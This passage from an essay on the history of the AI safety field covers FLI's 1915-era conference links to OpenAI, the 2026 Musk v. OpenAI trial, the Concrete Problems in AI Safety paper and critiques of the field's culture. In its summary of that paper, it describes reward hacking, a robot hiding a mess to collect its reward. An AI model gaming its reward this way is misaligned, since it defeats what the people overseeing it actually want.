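Musk, Christiano and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, were all in Puerto Rico in January 2015. That December Musk and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Christiano later joined it. This overlap does not show that OpenAI originated at the conference. Two other co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, do not appear in FLI's group photograph, and neither does Dario Amodei, who attended the dinner where the project took shape and later led OpenAI's safety team.

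Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the company's charitable purpose, and the trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. He testified that OpenAI began with a single insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for caring more about people than about intelligent machines (Fortune, 2026; Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026; The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk added that Google then had all the money, computers and talent.

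Tegmark witnessed an argument between Musk and Page at a party and described it in *Life 3.0*. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, before FLI existed, while *The New York Times* dated it to July 2015, six months after the Puerto Rico conference.

Documents in the case support the part about Google. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project" for AI. He thought nobody could stop people from developing advanced AI, and it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The Inquirer, citing pretrial evidence, reported that the two men came together that year over a plan to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would.

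Musk's account is not neutral, because he wanted the jury to believe that safety was OpenAI's original purpose. A quarrel with a rival billionaire is also a more dramatic story than a weekend conference. The court didn't settle the matter. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, and that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

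Neither Musk's explanation nor Altman's email depends on the conference. Musk already feared AI when he attended. He and Sutskever could have talked in Puerto Rico, but nobody has published evidence that they did, or that it led to anything. The conference more clearly affected Musk's gift to FLI, though he gave much more to OpenAI. The $1 billion that Campos and Schiff credit to him and other donors was a pledge, and the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) puts Musk's actual contribution at $38 million.

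### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and three colleagues at Google and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Campos and Schiff consider it one of the main reasons that AI safety entered mainstream academic research. The paper describes five problems, with a cleaning robot as the running example:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
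- **Reward hacking:** the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot has to learn what its owner wants when the owner can check only some of its work.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot may try new ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned to clean an office and now has to work in a factory.

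A machine learning researcher could run experiments on each problem without taking any view on superintelligence. *Mind the Gap!* credits the paper with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical research agenda.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has more documented connections to FLI than OpenAI does. Among its authors, Christiano had a 2015 FLI grant, as did Steinhardt's supervisor, Liang, and Amodei had helped to judge the applications. Christiano's project on oversight and Dietterich's on unfamiliar objects are close to two of the paper's five problems. The paper also cites the 2015 open letter and the research priorities document as earlier calls for work on safety.

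This doesn't prove that FLI's competition gave them the idea. Amodei was already advising Open Philanthropy on AI when he read the applications, and the authors worked at companies where such failures were easy to observe. But several of the authors had thought about these problems in work that FLI paid for or asked them to judge, so FLI can more plausibly claim a small part in this paper than in the founding of OpenAI.

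### Did the meetings speed up advanced AI?

Some people in AI safety think their field has made the danger worse. They argue that warnings about superintelligence persuaded rich and talented people that it was possible and led them to compete to build it. Safety research can also make AI systems more useful, which attracts more investment. Campos and Schiff report that the community calls this a "capabilities externality". Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes partly for fear of helping AI to advance.

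Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. A group that wanted to prevent an AI disaster thus helped finance the first company with the stated aim of building AGI, though this happened about four years before FLI began.

FLI may have contributed to the creation of OpenAI and to the training method behind ChatGPT. If the conference had pushed Musk towards OpenAI, it would deserve part of the blame for the race between OpenAI and Google, and part of the credit for OpenAI's safety team. The trial gives little reason to assign it much of either. Christiano's work on human feedback is a stronger case, because FLI paid him to think about oversight and the method made chatbots much easier to sell. But DeepMind researchers co-authored the 2017 paper, and other groups were also trying to train programs on human judgements.

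Campos and Schiff describe a similar dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money slightly earlier or from other donors, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. This defence is even stronger for FLI's grants, which were much smaller and went mostly to universities. Transformer also points out that when OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018, it needed only a handful of specialised processors, which a university could have afforded, so someone else would probably have done it soon.

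Altogether, the meetings may have brought advanced AI forward slightly, and nobody has a good way to measure by how much.

### Did one community shape the field too narrowly?

Other critics accept that existential-risk groups built much of the field but object to the result. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career with help from the community's advisers, take a job at an AI company and read safety research on the community's forums. At each step, the student would mostly meet people with the same assumptions.

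*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two dangers, heavy reliance on personal trust and everyone coming to think alike. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can check them.

Transformer reports that researchers and their funders often live and work in the same few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and that some are friends or couples. It also reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety blamed Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers for what he considered a misguided rush into one kind of interpretability research. Other researchers complained that newcomers to this research were rediscovering methods that academics in natural language processing already had.

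*Whose Safety?* (2026) describes a field that developed mainly outside universities, and draws on an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the field's intellectual roots lie partly in a second wave of eugenics. They connect the field to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and to effective altruism. If they are right, this history could help explain why the field spent so little time on people whom AI systems were already harming, though it would not show that a particular safety method fails.

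FLI is part of this history, since Tallinn co-founded both it and CSER, and eight of its 37 winning teams came from effective altruism. But its first grant round was broader than the critics describe, and funded work on unemployment, liability, weapons and fairness between agents. FLI narrowed its focus in 2018, when it restricted its second grant competition to AGI.

Most of the concentration that Ahmed and her colleagues describe came later, as one funder grew much larger than the others. *Studying People to Study AI* adds that the field has since broadened in response to such criticism, with more work on governance and on the organisations that use AI. Academics also contributed to the field's early isolation. If most of them saw the subject as like a strange religion, as Saphra suggested, its supporters had little choice but to publish on their own websites and hire people they knew.
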